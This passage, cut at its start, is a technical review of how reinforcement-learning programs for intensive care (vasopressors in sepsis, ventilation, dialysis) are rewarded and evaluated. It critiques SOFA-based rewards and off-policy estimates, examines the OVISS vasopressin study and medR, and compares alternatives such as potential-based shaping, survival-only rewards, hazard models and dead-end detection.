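| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |

The paper's own program ranked first of ten under weighted importance sampling but last under the doubly robust estimate, which ranked giving every patient maximum doses second. Random doses ranked above conservative Q-learning on both measures. When an estimate ranks an obviously dangerous policy this high, a small estimated gain for a trained policy is weak evidence of a real improvement.

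The paper defines only one sepsis reward, the SOFA reward with the cutoff at 6, which has no survival term. Even if the two methods had agreed, they would apparently have agreed about SOFA rather than survival.

### Distance from the doctors' dose

Many studies add a plot that appears to avoid the problem because it shows real deaths. For each step, researchers subtract the dose the doctors gave from the dose the policy recommends, then plot mortality against the difference. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, they conclude that patients do best when doctors follow the policy.

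The plot can give this result for a useless policy. Suppose 300 patients fall into three groups, and the doctors give every patient the right dose of norepinephrine:

| Illness | Patients | Dose given (μg/kg/min) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Moderate | 100 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Severe | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

A policy of giving nobody the drug matches the doctors only for the mildly ill, so mortality is 5% where the difference between its dose and theirs is zero. Mortality rises to 15% and then 50% as the difference grows. A policy that copies the doctors has a difference of zero for all 300 patients, so its mortality there is 23%. The first policy therefore looks better on the plot, even though it would withhold a necessary drug from 200 people. In Huang and colleagues' data, mortality rises in the same way for a policy of giving nothing.

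Fang and colleagues turned the plot into a number, ω (omega). They randomly selected equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, then ranked them by the distance between the doctors' dose and the policy's. ω is the percentage of the closer half who survived. A policy whose doses are unrelated to survival would score about 50%. In the example above, giving nobody the drug would score about 74%. Copying the doctors would score 50% because every distance would be zero.

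Fang and colleagues' results include a similar case. Huang and colleagues' program, trained with the SOFA reward, has an ω of 51.5% for vasopressors, barely above chance. A program with hand-written dose limits scores 59.9%, although its largest recommended dose is 0.0011 μg/kg/min. Fang and colleagues call that dose insufficient to treat patients. Their best program scores 65.2% and never recommends more than 0.11 μg/kg/min. Because survivors tend to need less vasopressor, any policy that recommends very little will be close to the treatment many of them received.

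The same confounding could affect *medR*'s measure of agreement with the treatment that survivors received. Adjusting for how ill each patient was before the dose would help, but agreement with doctors still can't show the value of a treatment they never gave.

### Vasopressin in septic shock

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) tested its policy more thoroughly, using records from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The study examined when patients already receiving norepinephrine should also start vasopressin, another drug that raises blood pressure. It covered 14,453 patients at 232 US hospitals. The researchers trained the program on 3,608 patients from California, then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from other hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the program could recommend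 starting vasopressin or waiting.

The journal article describes the reward as a weighted combination of mortality, SOFA, lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website about intensive care research, gives the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20, in the last hour |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| SOFA falls over the next 6 hours | +3 |
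| Lactate falls over the next 6 hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next 4 hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure under 65 mmHg rises to 65 or more over the next 4 hours | +1 |

The program receives this reward every hour, so it is rewarded several times for the same improvement. If SOFA drops by one point and stays there, the program earns 3 points for each of the six hours before the drop. The total of 18 is nearly as large as the penalty for death. A rise in SOFA carries no penalty in this list, so the program also earns points when the score goes up and comes back down.

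The reward may also favor vasopressin regardless of its effect on survival. The drug lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, and the original SOFA table doesn't count vasopressin. If norepinephrine falls from 0.12 to 0.08 μg/kg/min, the circulation score falls from 4 to 3. The lower score and the lower dose together earn 18 + 4 = 22 points, unless the researchers converted vasopressin into an equivalent norepinephrine dose. Patients who recover would earn these points later anyway, when doctors withdraw norepinephrine, so the distortion mainly affects patients who don't recover.

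Another problem, noted by The Bottom Line, is that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours (44 points minus a 20-point penalty for death). Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, likewise warn that small repeated rewards can outweigh the penalty for death, and recommend repeating the analysis with a reward that prevents this.

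The program recommended vasopressin much more often than the doctors gave it, and for less severely ill patients:

| At the start of vasopressin, external hospitals | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients receiving it | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose (μg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/l) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Median hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |

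Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate the policy's value for the whole reward and for each part separately. The policy did better on all of them, including mortality. Estimating mortality separately guards against the circular test, but the result can't be converted into a number of lives saved. The estimated advantage for mortality is 29 points, more than the 20-point penalty for a death, so it must include something else or use another scale.

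Another analysis compared actual deaths according to whether the doctors' decision each hour matched the program's. It gave extra weight to decisions that were unusual for a patient in that condition, so that the matching and non-matching groups resembled each other in the recorded measurements. A match was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Unlike the dose-difference plot, this analysis adjusts for how ill the patients were.

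The data are still observational. The researchers had no information on the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control. A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both matching the program and mortality by a ratio of 1.46 each. For example, a team that starts vasopressin promptly may also give antibiotics promptly. When the researchers also adjusted for hospital and intensive care unit characteristics in the largest external group, the odds ratio was 0.87, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.01, which is compatible with no effect.

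Two checks for false positives were reassuring. The program's advice was not clearly associated with whether death fell in an odd or an even time block, which it should not affect. A fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began also did not appear to lower mortality.

The result was sensitive to the program's design. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance with two-hour windows and with equal reward weights. The article says all components were weighted equally, while The Bottom Line says only the components other than mortality were. In either case, the evidence for the policy depends on weights that Murray and colleagues say have not been empirically calibrated.

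Of the 2,362 patients for whom the program recommended vasopressin and the doctors gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour, so the evidence on the program's exact timing comes from few patients. The benefit also looks large compared with the randomized evidence. Murray and colleagues cite a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) for drugs of this type.

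Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, accepts that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes but does not think the study shows that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. The case for early treatment is also unsettled. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* attributes outcomes mainly to the severity of shock rather than to time cutoffs. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports potential benefits from starting earlier but describes the best timing as uncertain.

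A randomized trial can address part of this question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes assigning hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 μg/kg/min. The program's median of 0.20 lies between the two. However, the trial tests only dose thresholds, while the program's rule also depends on SOFA, lactate and time.

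### A sequence of tests

Researchers can find many of these problems before a trial by using existing records. They should start by evaluating every policy on survival alone, with a reward of 1 if the patient is alive at 90 days, 0 if the patient has died, and no discounting. The result is an estimated survival rate that can be compared with the actual rate under the doctors. The comparison should also include random doses, no treatment, maximum doses and a program that imitates the doctors. If maximum doses for everyone score well, the evaluation method has failed. For importance sampling, researchers should also report how many patients carry most of the weight, because an estimate from 10,000 records may depend on a handful of them.

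The next test is to retrain the program with several rewards while keeping everything else the same. Tan and colleagues did this well, using one algorithm with identical settings for every reward, including mortality alone, SOFA with lactate, and the NEWS2 early-warning score, and adding a random policy as a check. Tests of a SOFA reward should also include a version without the points for vasopressors. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model* weights the intermediate and terminal rewards separately, so it is easy to reduce the score's influence in stages. Each version needs several runs with different random starts. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many settings, then asking clinicians to assess them.

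Researchers should compare recommendations by severity, because doses that are too high for some patients and too low for others can cancel out in an average. Lu and colleagues found that for patients with SOFA scores below 5, their programs were 5 to 7 times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors, but for the sickest patients the programs rarely recommended the highest doses. Patients should be grouped by their SOFA score before treatment, leaving out the circulation points, because vasopressor use raises that part of the score.

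Large doses and sudden dose changes should be counted separately, because clinicians can recognize them as dangerous without any estimate of the policy's value. Fang and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues' program recommended more than 0.75 μg/kg/min of vasopressor in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the doctors. The program changed the dose by more than 0.75 μg/kg/min between two steps in 21% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the doctors.

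Finally, researchers should look for steps where the score and the patient's outcome disagree. The examples in the table are treatments that could cause the disagreement:

| Change in SOFA after the step | Patient survived | Patient died |
|---|---|---|
| Score fell | Score and outcome agree | Dialysis lowered creatinine, or doctors replaced norepinephrine with a drug SOFA doesn't count |
| Score rose | Doctors started norepinephrine or a ventilator in time | Score and outcome agree |

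A single disagreement proves little, since a patient may improve today and die next week of something else. It is a warning sign if a treatment appears in one of these cells far more often than among similar patients elsewhere. Suppose the policy recommends more of a treatment that often precedes a falling score and death, or less of one that often precedes a rising score and survival. Researchers can then remove that treatment's direct effect on the score and retrain the program. If the recommendation disappears, it came from how SOFA assigns points.

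## Ways to repair or replace a score-based reward

If these tests show that a recommendation stems from the score, researchers can correct the reward's formula or reduce the score's role in training. The simplest correction is to multiply the next score by the discount factor before comparing it with the current one. Under certain conditions, the score then speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

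### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for a general method called potential-based shaping. As Riachi and colleagues describe it, researchers choose any function of the patient's state, called the potential and written Φ (phi). At every step they add to the reward

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The core of the proof is short. If a patient passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards have a discounted sum of

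[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so it cancels. If the potential is zero once the stay has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Treatment cannot change the state in which the patient arrived, so every course of treatment receives the same added amount. The same argument applies from any later state s, where shaping shifts all 25 Q-values by −Φ(s) and leaves their order unchanged.

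With Raghu and colleagues' weight, the potential for SOFA would be −0.125 × SOFA, and the shaping reward would be 0.125 × (SOFA − γ × SOFA′). The table shows two patients who start at a SOFA score of 9 and survive after three decisions, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Decision | First patient's SOFA | Shaping reward | Second patient's SOFA | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 → 7 | +0.259 | 9 → 10 | −0.113 |
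| 2 | 7 → 4 | +0.380 | 10 → 4 | +0.755 |
| 3 | 4 → end of stay | +0.500 | 4 → end of stay | +0.500 |
| Discounted total | | 1.125 | | 1.125 |

Both totals equal 0.125 × 9. The first decision still gets immediate feedback, positive for one patient and negative for the other, but the program cannot increase its total by lowering the score.

Shaping also cancels the penalty for starting norepinephrine. If the drug raises SOFA from 5 to 7, the shaping reward for that step is 0.2475 lower than if the score had stayed at 5. But the Q-values in the next state are 0.25 higher, because later shaping rewards will make up for the two-point rise. Discounted by one step, 0.25 becomes 0.2475, which offsets the lower reward and leaves only the drug's effect on survival.

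Riachi and colleagues point out that Raghu and colleagues' reward does not have the required form. Its SOFA change term comes close, as a little algebra shows:

−0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA) = F − 0.125 × (1 − γ) × SOFA′

The change term is therefore a shaping reward plus a penalty on the next score. The discount factor determines how much this penalty matters. The table's figures are calculated from the first of 18 decisions, using the terminal reward of ±15.

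| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra penalty per step at a SOFA score of 8 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Discounted total if the score stays at 8 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Discounted reward for survival | 12.6 | 0.11 |
| Gain in survival worth as much as keeping SOFA one point lower throughout | 0.08 percentage points | 55 percentage points |

The extra penalty is negligible at a discount factor of 0.99 but can easily outweigh survival at 0.75. DeepVent, the ventilation program with the APACHE II reward, uses 0.75. At its first decision, keeping the score one point lower for the whole record raises the expected return by 0.023 through the extra penalty alone, while certain survival instead of certain death raises it by only 0.015. Replacing A − A′ with A − 0.75 × A′ in the corrected formula would remove the extra penalty, except for the final score's contribution.

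The other parts of Raghu and colleagues' formula need larger changes. The penalty for an unchanged score must be removed because it is not a difference between two potentials. The lactate term takes the tanh of the change in lactate. A shaping reward would instead take the tanh of each lactate value and use the difference, which closes the lactate loophole. Huang and colleagues' cutoff could also move into the potential, where a poorly chosen cutoff might slow learning but would not change the best policy. But their reward has no terminal part, so if all of it became shaping, every policy would receive the same total reward and the program would have nothing to learn.

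Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but only a good one speeds up learning. Riachi and colleagues note that choosing a good one generally takes knowledge of the field. Ideally, the potential would equal the reward a patient can expect under the best treatment. The best action would then have a Q-value of zero and all others a negative one, so the program would need to look only one step ahead. If a SOFA point is worth 0.9, as in the earlier illustration based on mortality, a weight of 0.125 per point is far from this ideal. With proper shaping, researchers could use 0.9 without the score affecting the best policy.

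### When the guarantee fails

The potential must be zero at the end of the episode. Raghu and colleagues give only the terminal reward at the last step, so the last score never cancels. The correction is to add 0.125 × SOFA at that step, both for survivors and for patients who died. A patient who ends at 20 gets a larger addition because the program has already lost that amount as the score rose. Without the correction, a survivor who ends at 2 receives 1.0 more reward than one who ends at 10, which is equivalent to raising the chance of survival by 3.3 percentage points. Researchers may want such a difference because survivors are not equally healthy, but they should choose its size deliberately.

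The state must also include the score, which Wu and colleagues used only in the reward in their 2023 study. Suppose two patients have identical network inputs, but one has a SOFA score of 7 because of an ongoing norepinephrine infusion and the other has a score of 4. The doctors continue the drug in the first patient and give none to the second. With a shaping reward at the study's weight of 0.6 per point, the Q-value for giving the drug would be 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 too high relative to giving none, because the network's inputs omit the difference in starting scores. With survival and death 48 points apart, this error is equivalent to almost 4 percentage points of survival.

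The guarantee also requires enough data to learn the Q-values exactly. In the norepinephrine example, the network has to learn that Q-values are 0.25 higher at a score of 7 than at 5. If it learns a difference of only 0.1, the drug still carries a penalty of about 0.15. Such errors are most likely at very high scores, where there are few records.

Shaping preserves the faults of the terminal reward as well as its merits. If the terminal reward ignores deaths after intensive care, no choice of potential will correct this.

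### A potential written by a language model

*medR* borrows the form of potential-based shaping but has no survival reward underneath. A large language model writes the reward as computer code. Its formula is

r = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × cost of the treatment

The paper describes three "drives" that make up this reward. Two of them are inside the potential:

- *Survival* scores each measurement from 0 to 1 according to how close it is to a healthy value.
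- *Confidence* multiplies that score by a weight that shrinks as the measurement gets older. In the sample function for sepsis, a six-hour-old value has a weight of 0.37.

The third, *competence*, is a penalty for treatment that rises with the dose. The whole potential also shrinks over time to discourage unnecessarily long stays, with a half-life of 48 hours in the sepsis function.

To build the reward, the researchers first give the language model summary statistics for every measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model selects the most important measurements in several runs, a majority vote across the runs settles the final set, and clinicians check it. The model then writes several candidate reward functions. The researchers grade each candidate by how well its total reward for a patient correlates with a good outcome,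 recent measurements, and improvement at low doses. A search algorithm finds the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three, and the researchers take the one closest to a perfect result.

SOFA remains part of this process. The instructions tell the language model to exclude measurements that follow directly from treatment, yet all three sample functions in the paper include SOFA, which counts vasopressor doses. The outcome used for grading also includes SOFA, since it gives a patient credit for survival and for the share of hours in which SOFA stays close to its admission value. As printed, this second part scores a recovery from 12 to 4 no higher than a deterioration from 4 to 12.

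Because the potentials cancel, the program's total reward depends only on the first and last states and the penalties for treatment. If the potential were zero at the end, as the theorem requires, only the penalties would vary, and the best policy would be never to treat anyone. *medR* avoids this by keeping the last potential, so the program is rewarded when a patient's measurements are healthy at the end of the record, and a death affects the reward only through the measurements that precede it.

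The sample function for sepsis also weighs its parts oddly. These are the approximate amounts at the start of a stay, when all other measurements are fresh:

| Event | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| SOFA falls from 8 to 7 | +0.003 |
| SOFA falls from 23 to 0 | +0.05 |
| Staff repeat a six-hour-old lactate test (confidence part only) | +0.035 |
| One hour at the lowest vasopressor dose | −0.06 |

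The penalty for an hour of the smallest dose is larger than the reward for the greatest possible SOFA improvement. The paper reports that its policies give lower doses than policies trained with handwritten rewards and attributes this to efficiency, but a penalty this large could produce low doses even where patients need more. A repeated test earns a reward just for being recent, although a much worse result can cancel that reward. Treatments can therefore look good simply because doctors test patients more often when they start a drug. The sample code may not match what the researchers ran, because each of the three printed functions uses at least one name that it never defines.

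The researchers estimated each policy's value with weighted importance sampling. Higher values are better, and the dialysis task covers only 857 patients.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate only (SOFA for sepsis) | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and intermediate | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
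| *medR* with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

For sepsis, the simple SOFA reward did almost as well as *medR*, and their confidence intervals overlap. For dialysis, *medR*'s interval runs from −52.7 to −16.5, which includes the scores of all the other trained policies in the table. *medR* clearly beats the handwritten rewards only for ventilation, and even there its interval overlaps that of a simpler method in which a language model spreads the credit for survival or death over a patient's steps.

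To compare all policies on the same scale, the researchers used rewards generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. These values therefore show how closely each policy matches the treatment those rewards favor, and they are not survival estimates.

The evidence for using a difference in potentials is better. Removing this part of the formula lowered the reward's correlation with good outcomes from 0.68 to 0.44 for sepsis and from 0.69 to 0.41 for ventilation. But like *medR*'s mortality check, this result comes from patients treated by their doctors and doesn't show how a policy trained on the reward would perform.

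### Rewarding survival alone

Researchers can also drop the score. The 2018 sepsis study by Komorowski and colleagues, known as the AI Clinician, used only a terminal reward of ±100, based on 90-day survival. Such a reward has no weights or cutoffs to choose, and a vasopressor or ventilator can change it only by changing the outcome.

The discount factor still matters. With the AI Clinician's factor of 0.99, a death 17 steps in the future carries a penalty of 84 instead of 100, so the program gains 16 points by postponing a death that it cannot prevent. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas removed this effect in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulator built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients that largely follows the AI Clinician's design. They set the reward at 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discount, so the expected total reward is the probability of survival.

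The simulator groups patients into 716 states and allows the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Choudhary and colleagues calculated the best possible policy exactly and then let five standard algorithms learn by treating simulated patients.

| Policy | Survival | Simulated patients needed to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 78% | none |
| Doctors' treatment | 78% | none |
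| Best possible | 88% | none |
| Sarsa | 79% | 105,000 |
| Soft actor-critic | 83% | 324,000 |
| Q-learning | 84% | 286,000 |
| Deep Q-network | 86% | 242,000 |
| Proximal policy optimization | 86% | 387,000 |

The deep Q-network could try any treatment on its patients, and it still needed about 14 times as many patients as the records contain. A program that learns only from the records has less data, and its task is harder because it cannot try treatments itself.

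Although random treatment did as well as the doctors in the simulator, this doesn't show that random dosing is safe. If doctors gave a treatment 20 times or fewer in a given state, the simulator replaces it with a random choice among the more common ones, so dangerous treatments cannot occur. The 88% may also be too high. If 21 patients receive a treatment and 78% survive, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so one of several equally good treatments will often look better than the others by chance.

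Learning from survival alone takes a lot of data. Suppose patients in a certain state have a 78% chance of survival with one dose and an 80% chance with another. A trial would need about 6,500 patients per dose to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, and that would settle only one choice in one state. Algorithms reduce this number by sharing information between states, but Riachi and colleagues note that rewarding only survival also makes off-policy estimates more variable. They add that it leaves out secondary aims such as a shorter stay or lower costs.

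For its survival-only comparison, *medR* counts deaths only up to discharge from intensive care, because the program does not control what happens afterwards. This removes some noise but misses the late deaths that were common in the Finnish study. Counting deaths up to 90 days is safer if there are enough patients.

### Predicted risk of death

A mortality model can provide a number at every step without the fixed points of SOFA. It learns from past patients how strongly each measurement is associated with death, so nobody has to decide how much lactate should count compared with platelets. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Peng and colleagues that used such a model. Apart from a stray factor in the printed formula, the reward is

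r = log[p / (1 − p)] − log[p′ / (1 − p′)]

Here p is the predicted risk of death now, and p′ is the predicted risk at the next step. The program receives a reward when the log odds of death fall.

Because of the logarithm, lowering the risk from 20% to 10% gives a reward of 0.81 and lowering it from 2% to 1% gives 0.70, although the first change would prevent ten times as many deaths. Using the difference in risk, p − p′, would instead give rewards of 0.10 and 0.01, in proportion to the deaths prevented.

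The program also inherits the model's errors. Riachi and colleagues point out that the predicted risk depends on how doctors treated their patients. If doctors quickly and successfully treat everyone whose blood pressure falls below 50 mmHg, the model learns that a pressure that low is not very dangerous, and a program rewarded with its predictions may leave such low pressure untreated. If the model's inputs include vasopressor doses or the SOFA score, it may also rate patients as sicker as soon as they receive a vasopressor. And a treatment can improve the measurements the model uses without preventing deaths, like drug A in the earlier example.

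Using the prediction as a potential solves much of this. Suppose the terminal reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, rewards are not discounted, and the potential is the predicted chance of survival. If a patient's prediction rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the program receives a reward of 0.2. The final reward is then 0.1 if the patient survives and −0.9 if the patient dies. The total is always the actual outcome minus the first prediction, so a wrong prediction along the way can slow learning, but the final step corrects it. Riachi and colleagues suggest mortality risk as a potential, and researchers who already have a mortality model need to change only one line of code.

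### A survival probability instead of a discount

Nanayakkara uses a mortality model in a different place. His program learns the probability that a patient survives the intensive care stay:

Q(s, a) = [1 − h(s, a)] × max Q(s′, a′), averaged over the states s′ that may follow

The hazard h(s, a) is the risk of dying within the next hour if a patient in state s receives treatment a. The Q-value is 1 when a patient leaves intensive care alive and 0 at death. Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, this version has no intermediate rewards and uses the chance of surviving the next hour instead of a fixed discount factor.

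If the hazard of death is 0.1% an hour for three days, the chance of survival is 0.999⁷², or 93%. A treatment that halves the hazard raises that chance to 96%. A clinician can understand these numbers directly, but can hardly do the same with a sum of SOFA points, lactate changes and discounted survival.

The inputs to Nanayakkara's hazard model include SOFA and four of its organ scores. The model estimates from deaths how much a point should count, so researchers no longer decide this themselves. It can still attribute a drug's effect on the score to a change in the patient's condition, but the treatment is also an input, so the model could learn to distinguish the two.

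The probabilities depend on the accuracy of the hazard model, and Nanayakkara describes no correction for oversampling patients who died. If the model estimated the hourly hazard at 1% instead of 0.1%, the estimated chance of surviving three days would fall from 93% to 48%. The method also appears to count deaths twice, because the records already include patients who died, who are given a value of 0, and the hazard then lowers the values of the other patients.

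Nanayakkara compared the method with an ordinary program that received only a terminal reward. The method's Q-values distinguished much more clearly between survivors and patients who died. With the ordinary program, the median value in the last 24 hours before death was still above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The new program's treatment recommendations are less reassuring. It advised neither fluid nor vasopressor in 60% of hours, compared with 28% for the doctors. It recommended some vasopressor about as often as the doctors gave it (18% and 17% of hours), but recommended the higher dose level in only 1.5% of hours, compared with 8.2% for the doctors. Nanayakkara does not claim that his policy is better than the doctors'. Other researchers found a similar tendency towards little treatment with SOFA rewards and with rewards based on survival alone, so changing the objective does not solve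 the problem of scarce data.

### Using the score and survival in turn

A weighted sum lets a large enough improvement in the score outweigh a loss of survival. Researchers can prevent this by using the two one after the other. Suppose a program has these estimates for five doses in the same state:

| Dose | Estimated survival | Expected change in SOFA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | −0.6 |
| Low | 80% | +0.4 |
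| Medium | 81% | −0.3 |
| High | 79% | −0.5 |
| Maximum | 70% | −0.8 |

Choosing by SOFA alone would select the maximum dose, which has the worst survival. If the program first excludes every dose whose estimated survival is more than 3 percentage points below the best estimate, the low, medium and high doses remain, and choosing among them by SOFA selects the high dose. If the estimates are right, using SOFA this way lowers survival by at most 3 percentage points. The margin should reflect the uncertainty in the estimates, because the choice depends largely on noise if the margin is too narrow and almost entirely on SOFA if it is too wide.

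*Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) uses the opposite order. It first removes actions using all the available rewards, including intermediate ones, and then trains the final program on survival alone, with the remaining actions. The program needs less data because it has fewer actions to compare. But the score can remove a good treatment before survival is considered. If SOFA penalizes norepinephrine for the points it adds, a strict first stage could rule out the drug for patients who need it.

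One cautious rule is to remove an action only if another is better on every goal. In the table, this removes only the low dose, because the medium dose is better on both goals. Riachi and colleagues describe a program by Cheng and colleagues that applied a stricter version of this rule to blood tests. The program kept separate estimates for SOFA, changes in treatment, information gained and cost, and ordered a test only if doing so looked better on all four by a chosen margin. Riachi and colleagues say that including SOFA was a mistake, because ordering a test does not directly change the score. Doctors test the sickest patients most often, and those patients' scores stay high, so frequent testing looks harmful.

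Another approach aims only to identify treatments to avoid. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) look for states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. A program can estimate the risk of death by learning Q-values with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else and no discount. A Q-value of −0.3 then means a 30% risk of death even with the best later treatment, and a state in which every action is close to −1 is a dead end. The researchers propose that a policy should avoid each treatment with a probability at least as high as that treatment's chance of leading to a dead end.

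Identifying dead ends, the states that look hopeless, helps with credit assignment because the program does not have to attribute a death to the last doses given. The reward does not use the score. However, records can show only that patients died under the treatments doctors tried. A state may look hopeless because nobody gave the treatment that would have worked, or because doctors and families had decided to stop treatment.

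Wu and colleagues use SOFA to decide when a program should learn from doctors. For patients with a score below 5, they calculate the Q-value from the doctors' next action instead of the action with the highest estimated value. They chose this range because an earlier study had found better survival among mildly ill patients when the program's policy resembled the doctors'. This keeps the program from recommending unusual doses to people who are likely to recover anyway, but it does not protect the sickest patients.

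The change raised estimated survival only from 97.49% to 97.81%, and the estimates are doubtful. Wu and colleagues converted each policy's expected reward into a survival rate with a curve learned from the records, using separate curves for programs with 45 and 37 measurements. An expected reward of 21.5 became 89% survival on one curve, while a lower reward of 20.2 became 94% on the other.

### Rewards inferred from doctors' choices

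Inverse reinforcement learning, which Yu and Huang used for their seven rewards, removes the need to guess the weights. Researchers still have to choose the measurements. Yu and Huang used a decision-tree method for this and found that PaO₂ and prothrombin time were the most important for mortality.

Riachi and colleagues explain that the result is ambiguous because many different rewards can lead to the same behavior. In a 2019 study of sedation and weaning from ventilators, a program with inferred reward weights matched the doctors' ventilator decisions 99.6% of the time and their sedative doses 54.2% of the time. A program that weighted all seven parts of the reward equally matched them 99.7% and 53.5% of the time, even though the inferred weights were far from equal.

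The method also assumes that the doctors' treatment was the best possible, which conflicts with the aim of improving on it. Learning only from patients who survived would leave out many of the most severe cases. Riachi and colleagues still consider inferred weights a useful starting point, because a safe policy should not differ too much from current practice.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | Failure it removes | Failure it leaves |
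|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping with SOFA | A sound terminal reward, SOFA in the state, a potential of zero at the end | Arbitrary weights and treatment points changing the best policy | A wrong terminal reward; errors from scarce data |
| Potential written by a language model, without a survival reward | Summary statistics, clinicians to check the measurements, outcomes for grading | Rewards that ignore the age of a measurement | No direct penalty for death; arbitrary dose costs |
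| Survival alone | Many patients and follow-up after discharge | Every error that comes from the score | Slow learning, noisy estimates, low doses for the sickest |
| Predicted risk as the reward | A mortality model | Fixed points and cutoffs | Treatments that lower the predicted risk but not mortality |
| Predicted risk as the potential | A mortality model and a survival reward | Prediction errors changing the best policy | Errors from scarce data |
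| Survival probability instead of a discount | An accurate hourly hazard model | Arbitrary weights and an arbitrary discount factor | Errors in the hazard model; deaths after intensive care |
| Ruling out actions by survival, then ranking by score | Survival estimates for each action and a margin | Large losses of survival in exchange for a better score | Wrong survival estimates |
| Ruling out actions by score, then choosing by survival | Intermediate rewards and a lenient first stage | The score having the last word | Good treatments removed because they raise the score |
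| Identifying dead ends | Enough deaths in similar states | Blame for treatments given when death was already certain | States that look hopeless because doctors never tried the right treatment |
| Rewards inferred from doctors | Records of good treatment | Guesswork in setting weights | Doctors' mistakes; several rewards that fit equally well |
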